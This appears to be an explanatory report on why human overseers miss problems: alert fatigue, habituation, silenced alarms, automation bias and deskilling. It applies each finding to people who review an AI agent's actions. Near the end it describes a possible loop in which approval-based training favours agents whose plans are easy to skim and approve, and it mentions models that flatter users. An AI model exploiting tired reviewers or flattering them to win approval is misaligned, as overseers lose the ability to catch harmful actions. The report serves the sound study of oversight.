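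People who first practice with frequent signals also detect more when signals later become rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to counter the effect of rarity, such as forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Planting known test cases among real ones applies the same idea, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not detect more cancers than having two people read each case.

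The value of feedback depends on when it comes. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who received periodic feedback during an 18-minute task lost less sensitivity than those who received none, but they still lost some. When targets are rare, feedback after every case appears to make people's criterion for reporting a target stricter, probably because it nearly always confirms that nothing was there. An agent's user may likewise learn to expect no problems each time they approve a request and the work continues without trouble.

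Feedback that draws attention to misses can make people too ready to report problems. In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses in summaries after each block of cases, and the participants reported cancer too readily. An honest summary for an agent's reviewer could only include misses that someone had later discovered.

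## How people respond to repeated alerts

People stop responding to alerts for at least three reasons. They may have learned that the alerts are usually wrong and so take them less seriously, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. They may respond less to a sight or sound because it has become familiar, which is called habituation. Or they may have turned the alert off. A more accurate detector should reduce the cry-wolf effect, but it would do less about habituation, and it can't help if the alert is off.

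### The cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by telling volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelling it. When he threatened them again, they reacted with less fear. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), he argued that a warning system loses some credibility with each false alarm.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how closely people's responses follow an alarm's reliability. Their participants worked on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% of them responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real, a pattern known as probability matching. The others took an all-or-none approach.

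Probability matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. If 75% of them are real, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If misses do more harm than needless responses, it can be best to respond to every alarm even when few are real.

In the agent example, the filter sends the reviewer 104 alerts a day, of which 4.3% are real. A reviewer who read only that share of the alerts, picked at random, would read four or five a day and see a harmful action about once every five days. Reading them all, at half a minute each, would take about 12 minutes per harmful action found. That time is well spent if the action would have deleted the only copy of an important file, so most alerts are worth reading even though any one of them is probably false.

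Ignoring unreliable alerts has benefits. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the warnings became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less and flew better. They had probably shifted some attention from the warnings to the flying.

Distrust of one alarm may also spread to others. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control in West Africa, warns that if frequent false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers might disregard alarms that are usually right.

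### Compliance and reliance

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes two responses to an alert system. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance is not acting when it raises none. The agent's reviewer complies by checking the actions that the filter flags, and relies on the filter by not checking the rest.

In theory, compliance should depend on the system's positive predictive value, which falls as false alarms increase. Reliance should depend on its negative predictive value, the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong, which falls as misses increase. The example filter's negative predictive value is 99.9%, so its silence is far more trustworthy than its alerts.

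*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether compliance and reliance are separate. If they were, false alarms would affect only compliance, and people could still relax when a system with many false alarms was silent. Students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. Some had an aid that tended to miss failures, and others had one that tended to give false alarms. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they harmed overall performance more. One likely reason is that people notice every false alarm but may never learn of a miss.

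Other experiments have given mixed results. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked while flying a simulated drone (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Participants had no aid, a perfect aid, or one that was 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction. In another experiment, misses also reduced compliance, though less than they reduced reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler found that compliance did not depend on how trustworthy the system's silence was, but that reliance depended partly on how trustworthy its alerts were (*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*). This agrees with Dixon and colleagues that false alarms can damage both compliance and reliance.

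If false alarms made the agent's reviewer distrust the filter altogether, the reviewer might start checking the 896 actions a day that it doesn't flag. At half a minute each, the reviewer would spend about seven and a half hours a day on these checks and find one harmful action every two days.

### Habituation to security warnings

People can habituate to a warning without judging whether it is reliable. They can habituate even to one that is usually right, as long as nothing noticeable follows from it.

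The clearest evidence comes from computer security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) showed people the same warnings repeatedly in a brain scanner. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second viewing. It dropped less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

The same group followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Brain scans and eye tracking over five workdays showed that attention to the warnings declined, though it partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people then installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end, they heeded the standard warnings much less. People who saw polymorphic warnings became less attentive more slowly and still heeded most of the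 warnings after three weeks.

The field experiment matters because less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. A person may need less effort to recognise something they have already read. The advantage of the polymorphic warnings suggests that habituation caused at least part of the decline, since changing a warning's appearance doesn't make it more accurate. The phone users could also have learned that ignoring a warning did them no harm, which would be closer to the cry-wolf effect.

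Doctors describe something similar. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One compared dismissing alerts to playing whack-a-mole. Another read a particular alert the first time, but later recognised it and assumed it was irrelevant without noticing which drugs it named. Some doctors began reading alerts again after changing roles or making a mistake, but the old habit tended to return.

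### Silencing alarms and the Guam crash

Staff sometimes turn off troublesome alarms. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes hospitals that deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because nurses had found them unsustainable. In an intensive-care study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before they received a manual on handling them. Ineffective responses included ignoring an alarm, responding late, and silencing or deactivating it without looking into its cause, so the figure doesn't show how many alarms nurses turned off.

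Someone who ignores an alarm can still respond the next time it sounds. Turning the alarm off prevents later alerts, including for colleagues who may not know it is off and may take the silence as a sign that all is well.

A silenced warning contributed to the crash of Korean Air Flight 801 in Guam on 6 August 1997. The Boeing 747 was approaching the island's airport at night in rain when it descended too early and hit a hill about three miles short of the runway. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

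Controllers at Guam had a system called Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low over the terrain. It had produced many nuisance alerts, so the Federal Aviation Administration had restricted it. The new settings suppressed all warnings within 54 nautical miles, leaving only a one-mile-wide ring active over the sea. Investigators calculated that an unrestricted system would have alerted the controller 64 seconds before impact, early enough to warn the crew.

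The investigators blamed the crash mainly on the captain's poor handling of the approach and on the other two crew members' failure to monitor it properly. They listed the FAA's restriction of the warning system as a contributing factor. A working system might not have prevented the crash, because the controller would still have had to notice the alert and the crew to climb in time.

Nuisance alerts were a problem in Guam and elsewhere. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) later estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at US centres that handle cruising aircraft were nuisance alerts, as were 61% at facilities that handle aircraft near airports. But the restriction at Guam also removed any useful warnings, and it covered the approach to the airport, where aircraft have to fly low.

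### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors when a new drug could interact dangerously with one the patient already takes. Doctors usually override the warning and prescribe the drug anyway. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled results from 16 articles and found an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reported a rate of 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

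Many of these overrides are correct. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may plan to monitor for side effects. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies of various drug alerts in which experts judged whether overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

Some overrides are dangerous, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode them most often, and judged 68% appropriate. The others put patients at risk of conditions such as very low blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal. The share of inappropriate overrides may differ among providers who override alerts less often.

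A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are clicking without thinking. At the hospital studied in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger, before they could override an alert. They still overrode 65% of the alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may also override an alert and then act on it by stopping one of the drugs or ordering a heart test.

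Drug alerts can help patients even though doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported that alerts improved prescribing. The true share may be lower if researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results.

### Repeated alerts about the same patient

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. One was cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which a particular alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it.

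A study of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City covered three and a half years of records. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, and because that rate could hardly fall further, the reminders are more informative about the effect of repeated alerts.

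Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that were repeats, meaning reminders they had already received about the same patient that year. Both reductions are relative, so a 30% reduction would lower a 20% acceptance rate to 14%. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had, so being busy did not by itself explain the overrides.

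Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They tracked six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, the reminder about flu vaccination for older patients. They suspect this was because patients who came in later had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders are a small sample, and the clinicians were already used to getting thousands of others a year. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, Embi and Leonard found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

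Low acceptance might also cause some of the repeats. A doctor who dismisses a vaccination reminder may see it again at the next visit, whereas giving the vaccine removes the reason for the reminder. The study compared clinicians and did not change how many alerts anyone received, so it can't distinguish this effect from repeats lowering acceptance.

Repeats may also be easier to dismiss because they contain nothing new. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied alerts for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors were more likely to override these with each additional alert, possibly because many patients had already taken the drug without trouble. If so, the doctors' judgement was reasonable.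 Software that took account of their earlier decisions would show them fewer needless alerts.

### How quickly nurses respond to alarms

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They filmed 210 hours of care by 36 nurses, using up to six cameras in each patient's room. Reviewers then judged whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it was correct and called for treatment or a consultation. Only 13% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on the general ward.

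The researchers measured how long a nurse took to enter or look into the room when an alarm sounded and no clinician was inside. They compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The times below come from a statistical model they fitted to the data.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
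| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the general ward, the slowdown came mostly from a minority of very slow responses. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses still answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest earlier non-actionable alarms. But a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour, compared with about 18 minutes in the lowest group. An average delay can therefore hide the cases that matter most. The highest group included only 58 alarms, however.

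Alert fatigue could explain these results, but so could other things. A patient who sets off many alarms may also need more care, which keeps the nurse busy, and the study was too small to adjust for workload. A nurse may also have learned that a restless baby keeps dislodging a sensor. That would be the cry-wolf effect limited to one patient, and the nurse might respond normally to other patients' alarms.

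A later study at the same hospital found that nurses could often tell which alarms were important. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when it was actionable. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took 1.2 minutes for alarms about deadly heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for others. Response times rose 15% with each hour of a shift. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to non-actionable alarms may matter more than the alarms of the past few hours.

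*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* found a similar pattern in Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and low-severity ones within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to high-severity alarms by one second, while only about five extra alarms an hour slowed the response to low-severity alarms by the same amount. Staff had not become equally slow to respond to all alarms, although confirming an alarm isn't the same as examining the patient.

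### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alerts lead people to ignore true ones or respond to them later, comes from US air traffic control. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts that warned controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them later, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often.

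Controllers often acted before the alert, which probably explains much of this result. They were already watching the aircraft on radar and could see most conflicts developing, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe the alert. Knowing the traffic may have made false alerts easier to understand, since two aircraft can come close enough to trigger an alert even though one is about to turn. And about half of the alerts were true, a far higher share than in many hospital wards.

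A person who reviews an agent's actions may not have these advantages. A programmer who has followed the agent's work closely is in a position somewhat like the controllers', but a reviewer who sees only the flagged actions knows little about what led to them and has less evidence for judging them, apart from the filter's past reliability.

### The dispute over measuring alert fatigue

Researchers often use the override rate as a sign of alert fatigue because software records it automatically. But like the approval rate for an agent's requests, it can't measure whether people read what they're responding to.

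*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) looked for better measures in 22 systematic reviews of medical alerts. Only one review gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. The number of alerts is a possible cause of fatigue, but it doesn't show whether anyone is fatigued. Only three reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate.

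Ray and colleagues suggest checking for fatigue by comparing how often people override different types of alert. Someone worn out by alerts would probably override all types at similar rates. If a doctor overrides mostly one type, they may have misjudged its importance, or the danger may be poorly explained in the alert. In that case, cutting the number of alerts might not help and could remove some that patients need. By this test, the New York clinicians were not simply worn out, because they accepted about a fifth of reminders but almost no drug alerts.

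Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This is a better measure because it counts correct overrides as good decisions. But nobody has validated it yet, and it requires experts to judge the right response to each alert. It could also miss people who were already fatigued when measurement began, since their responses might not get worse.

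Newton and colleagues object to measuring alert fatigue by behaviour alone, because they regard fatigue as a state of mind. Some of the doctors they interviewed dismissed familiar alerts within moments without feeling fatigued, and sometimes found them useful as quick reminders. Others felt fatigued because they read alerts carefully, which took time and effort. A researcher who looked only at response times could therefore classify the first group as fatigued and the second as attentive. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as recording what they do, although a doctor who no longer notices an alert can't report having missed it.

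## How people come to over-rely on automation

People who receive mostly false alerts learn to discount them. When a system is nearly always right, complacency and automation bias can leave the people overseeing it unprepared for its failures. If this continues long enough, they may lose the skill to check the system at all.

### Rare, hard cases and too little practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how people come to over-rely on automation in industrial plants. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, and the job of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

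Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while novices overshoot and then correct. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like a novice and struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Yet a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so it calls for more skill than ordinary operation.

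Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on what they had learned from manual work, and that their successors would never have that experience. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

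A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks an operator to check them. The operator can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even that can be difficult, since an automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault and hide it until it is beyond control.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies too. Operators also get practice from frequent alarms, so those whose systems work best, and rarely raise alarms, may need the most training. Similarly, a filter that removes most of an agent's requests before they reach the reviewer also takes away most of the reviewer's practice at judging them.

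The argument applies less well to approval requests in one respect. Bainbridge was mainly concerned with processes that keep running during a fault, and thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. When an agent has paused, its reviewer has time to investigate but still needs to know what to look for.

### A flight simulation with imperfect automation

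*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

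For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one. But when monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference.

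The second result rules out some simple explanations for the missed failures. Participants could evidently see the failures, and trust in the routine was not enough to make people miss them. Participants missed failures when they also had other tasks.

The constant condition included both a steadily poor routine and a steadily good one. This suggests that predictability, and not just a good record, can lead people to check less. Participants presumably stayed aware that the routine could fail when its reliability varied, but few designers would deliberately make a system worse to get this effect. Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if designers artificially increased its failures.

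### Why experts become complacent too

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes such findings to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks pays most attention to those that need constant input and less to the one a machine is handling. Until they notice a failure, they have little reason to change this, and may pay even less attention to the automated task. When the automated task is their only one, no other task competes for their attention.

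Their account also covers automation bias, which can lead a person to fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an omission error) or to follow its wrong advice (a commission error). Sometimes people look at the information that contradicts the machine but don't take it in. Similarly, Bainbridge noted that operators required to keep a log to hold their attention could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

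Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. This is what one would expect if attention is the cause. Experts also have competing tasks, and long experience with a reliable system gives them more evidence that checking finds nothing. A person told to check carefully has to take attention from another task, where neglect may be noticed immediately.

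On this account, a programmer who does other work while an agent runs is more likely to become complacent than someone who only reviews the agent. But the 1993 sessions lasted half an hour, and a full-time reviewer would still face the effects of long watches and rare problems.

### Better routine work and worse recoveries

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to find out what happens as machines take over more of a task. A task is treated as having four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which is higher if a system does more of a stage or also handles later stages.

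For each outcome, they calculated how consistently it rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | +0.51 |
| Performance when the automation broke down and the person took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but worsen recovery from breakdowns. The correlations measure how consistent these patterns were, not how much performance changed. Results also varied between experiments. In two of them, people felt more burdened with more automation. The average effect on workload fell just short of statistical significance.

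The trade-off was sharper in six experiments comparing systems that only supplied or analysed information with systems that also helped choose the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable because it comes from only two of the six experiments.

Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of a situation by choosing actions themselves. They recommend keeping people involved in those choices wherever a human takeover would matter. An AI agent chooses and carries out its own actions, so it is highly automated, and an approval request gives the user little more than a veto.

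Most of these experiments used students as participants, although the few with experts showed no clear difference. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can predict performance in any reasonably complex system from such data, because they consider the behaviour of these systems essentially unpredictable. If they are right, a company would learn more by studying its own reviewers at work than by looking up its agent's degree of automation.

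### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

Recent medical studies have tested automation bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked whether doctors with AI training are vulnerable when using a model is optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. Doctors in the group assigned flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

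Training and free choice were evidently not enough to protect the doctors. But both groups had access to advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Some of the gap could come from good advice helping the other group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than they were with no advice.

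Experience offers some protection against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. All of them could see the image, so they had the evidence to disagree.

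These experiments involved fictitious cases or planted errors, and people may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. The two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. These results suggest that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the comparison of notes did not test whether they would have caught a serious error.

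*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when advice is harder to check. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Both findings matter for AI agents, whose users may have only the agent's own account of why it wants to run a command.

### Colonoscopy after AI

Automation bias concerns what people do while a machine advises them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined how doctors performed without the machine after they had become used to it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The tool was then active on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three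 months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in roughly the three months after.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

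The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes in those months could have caused the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to accept more patients from waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test whether they hurried.

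The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, also below the 28.4% they found before the tool was introduced. Such tools have raised detection in randomised trials. If this one did too, something else, such as a change in the patients, was probably lowering detection in the AI examinations. However, the difference from the earlier period wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, and unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas, which matter most, were about as common per examination in both periods, but they were rare.

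Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience and probably didn't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the tool left the doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. A doctor who has lost the habit of searching carefully might recover faster than one who no longer knows what to look for, so the remedy depends on which happened.

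### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". As people hand more work to an agent, they have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and question a result. They know less about what the agent is doing, so they fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may assume that an agent's plan accurately describes its actions, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Beginners may never learn enough to notice a mistake.

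The paper describes a feedback loop that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions, including their approvals. A tired user might approve a confident summary that an alert user would question. If developers count that approval as a success, training could favour agents whose plans are easy to skim and approve, which would make careful review even harder.

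Studies of automation bias support the claim that people accept wrong output from AI, and the meta-analysis supports the claim that they recover less well when machines do more. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. The paper cites early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but these are little evidence of whether the same people could spot a harmful command. The paper presents the feedback loop as a possibility. It cites evidence that users prefer models that flatter them, which shows that approval can be a poor measure of quality but doesn't show that the whole loop occurs.

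The slogan also conflates delegating work with checking it. Most of the skill loss in the argument comes from no longer doing the work, and careful checking can itself be practice. Experts who read mammograms spend their careers looking for cancer in other people's images, and nobody would expect this to make them worse at it. A programmer who clicks "allow" all day practices neither programming nor careful checking. More accurately, delegating the work and checking it only superficially can degrade the overseer's skills.

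Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns information for the user to assess, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan unfolds. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. One of their remedies is regular work without AI, which resembles Bainbridge's period of manual control in each shift. This would maintain skills whether or not the feedback loop is real, but it would take up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

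### When light checking makes sense

Some of what looks like complacency is a sensible use of time. In the agent example, a reviewer who reads all 1,000 actions a day and catches 80% of the harmful ones spends about two hours for each harmful action stopped. If harmful actions became ten times rarer, stopping each one would take about 21 hours. If a typical harmful action did less damage than 21 hours of work is worth, the reviewer would be right not to read all 1,000.

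The same reasoning applies to the flight experiment. Participants who watched the automated routine more closely would have had less attention for tracking and fuel, so missing some failures may have been a reasonable tradeoff for doing the other tasks well. A low detection rate alone doesn't prove that people checked too little. Researchers would also need to know how serious each kind of error was and how much checking that justified.

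Saving effort is a weaker defence for the radiologists, who had to examine and rate each image anyway. It is also weaker when a mistake would harm someone other than the person saving time. A programmer might reasonably skim an agent's changes to their own draft, but skimming is harder to defend if a mistake would expose customers' passwords.

Light checking also depends on knowing how reliable the agent is, and people can't keep track of that if they stop checking. Reliability can change when a developer updates the model or a user gives the agent an unfamiliar kind of task. Suppose the reviewer of the safer agent reads 100 randomly chosen actions a day, which takes 50 minutes. The sample would include a harmful action only once every 20 days on average, so these checks would prevent little harm directly. But if the agent returned to its old rate of five harmful actions a day, one would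 appear in the sample about every two days, and the reviewer would probably notice the change within a week.

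## What an interruption costs and when to deliver it

A reviewer who checks 100 agent actions in one sitting interrupts other work once. If the same actions arrive one at a time through the day, the reviewer may spend no longer reading them but has to stop and resume other work up to 100 times. The burden of a request therefore depends on when it arrives as well as how long it takes to answer.

### From the alert to the return

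In *Task Interruptions*, Trafton and Monk divide an interruption into stages. Someone is working on a primary task, such as fixing a bug, when an alert announces a secondary task, such as reviewing an agent's request to delete a folder. There may be a short interruption lag before they switch, in which they finish a line of code or make a mental note. After they finish the secondary task, there is a resumption lag before they take up the primary one again, in which they work out what they were doing and what comes next.

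People may also have to recall the task to answer an approval request. A programmer who started the agent an hour ago has to remember what they asked it to do before judging whether deleting the folder makes sense.

Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed the memory-for-goals theory in 2002 to explain why returning takes time. In this theory, each of a person's goals has a level of activation, which rises when the person calls the goal to mind and decays when they don't. The most active goal guides what they do next. Over periods of up to a few tens of seconds, a simple formula gives the activation:

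activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the number of seconds since they formed it.

Suppose a programmer has called a coding goal to mind six times in nine seconds, which gives it an activation of 0.69. A request then takes up the next 27 seconds. By the end, the coding goal has fallen to 0, while the goal of answering the request, called to mind eight times in those 27 seconds, is at 0.43. If the programmer had thought about the code twice during the interruption, the coding goal would be at 0.29, still below the request's 0.43. A cue, such as seeing the unfinished line on the screen, has to add the remaining activation.

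The theory predicts that longer interruptions do more harm, and that preparation and cues reduce the harm. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) tested preparation on 17 people planning tank missions in a computer game. Some received an eight-second warning before each interruption, and the others received none. People with a warning prepared to resume in an average of 13.5 of 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the others. In the first session, the warned group also resumed about four seconds sooner. This advantage then faded because people without a warning got better at resuming.

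Eight seconds of warning is a lot to save four seconds, but Trafton and colleagues think a warning of one or two seconds might work as well. They also recommend clear cues to help people return to the interrupted task. An approval window that covers the code or moves the cursor would remove those cues.

### Errors after a few seconds

Answering a permission prompt can take only a few seconds. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) tested interruptions of about this length on 300 students. The students repeated a cycle of seven steps, each a different simple judgement about letters and digits on a screen. The word UNRAVEL gave the order of the steps, but nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, the students had to type a few characters into a box before they could continue.

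After interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, students immediately went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task, still raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. The effect was gone by the second step. The interruptions did not increase mistakes in the judgements themselves, so students could still do each step properly but had lost their place.

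The longer interruptions added only about 0.3 seconds to the next response and the shorter ones added nothing measurable, so a study that measured only resumption lag would have missed most of the harm. The shorter interruptions lasted no longer than an ordinary step, so simple decay of goals does not easily explain the harm they caused. Altmann and colleagues suggest that an interruption shifts the person's focus, which cuts off the activation that would have led to the next step.

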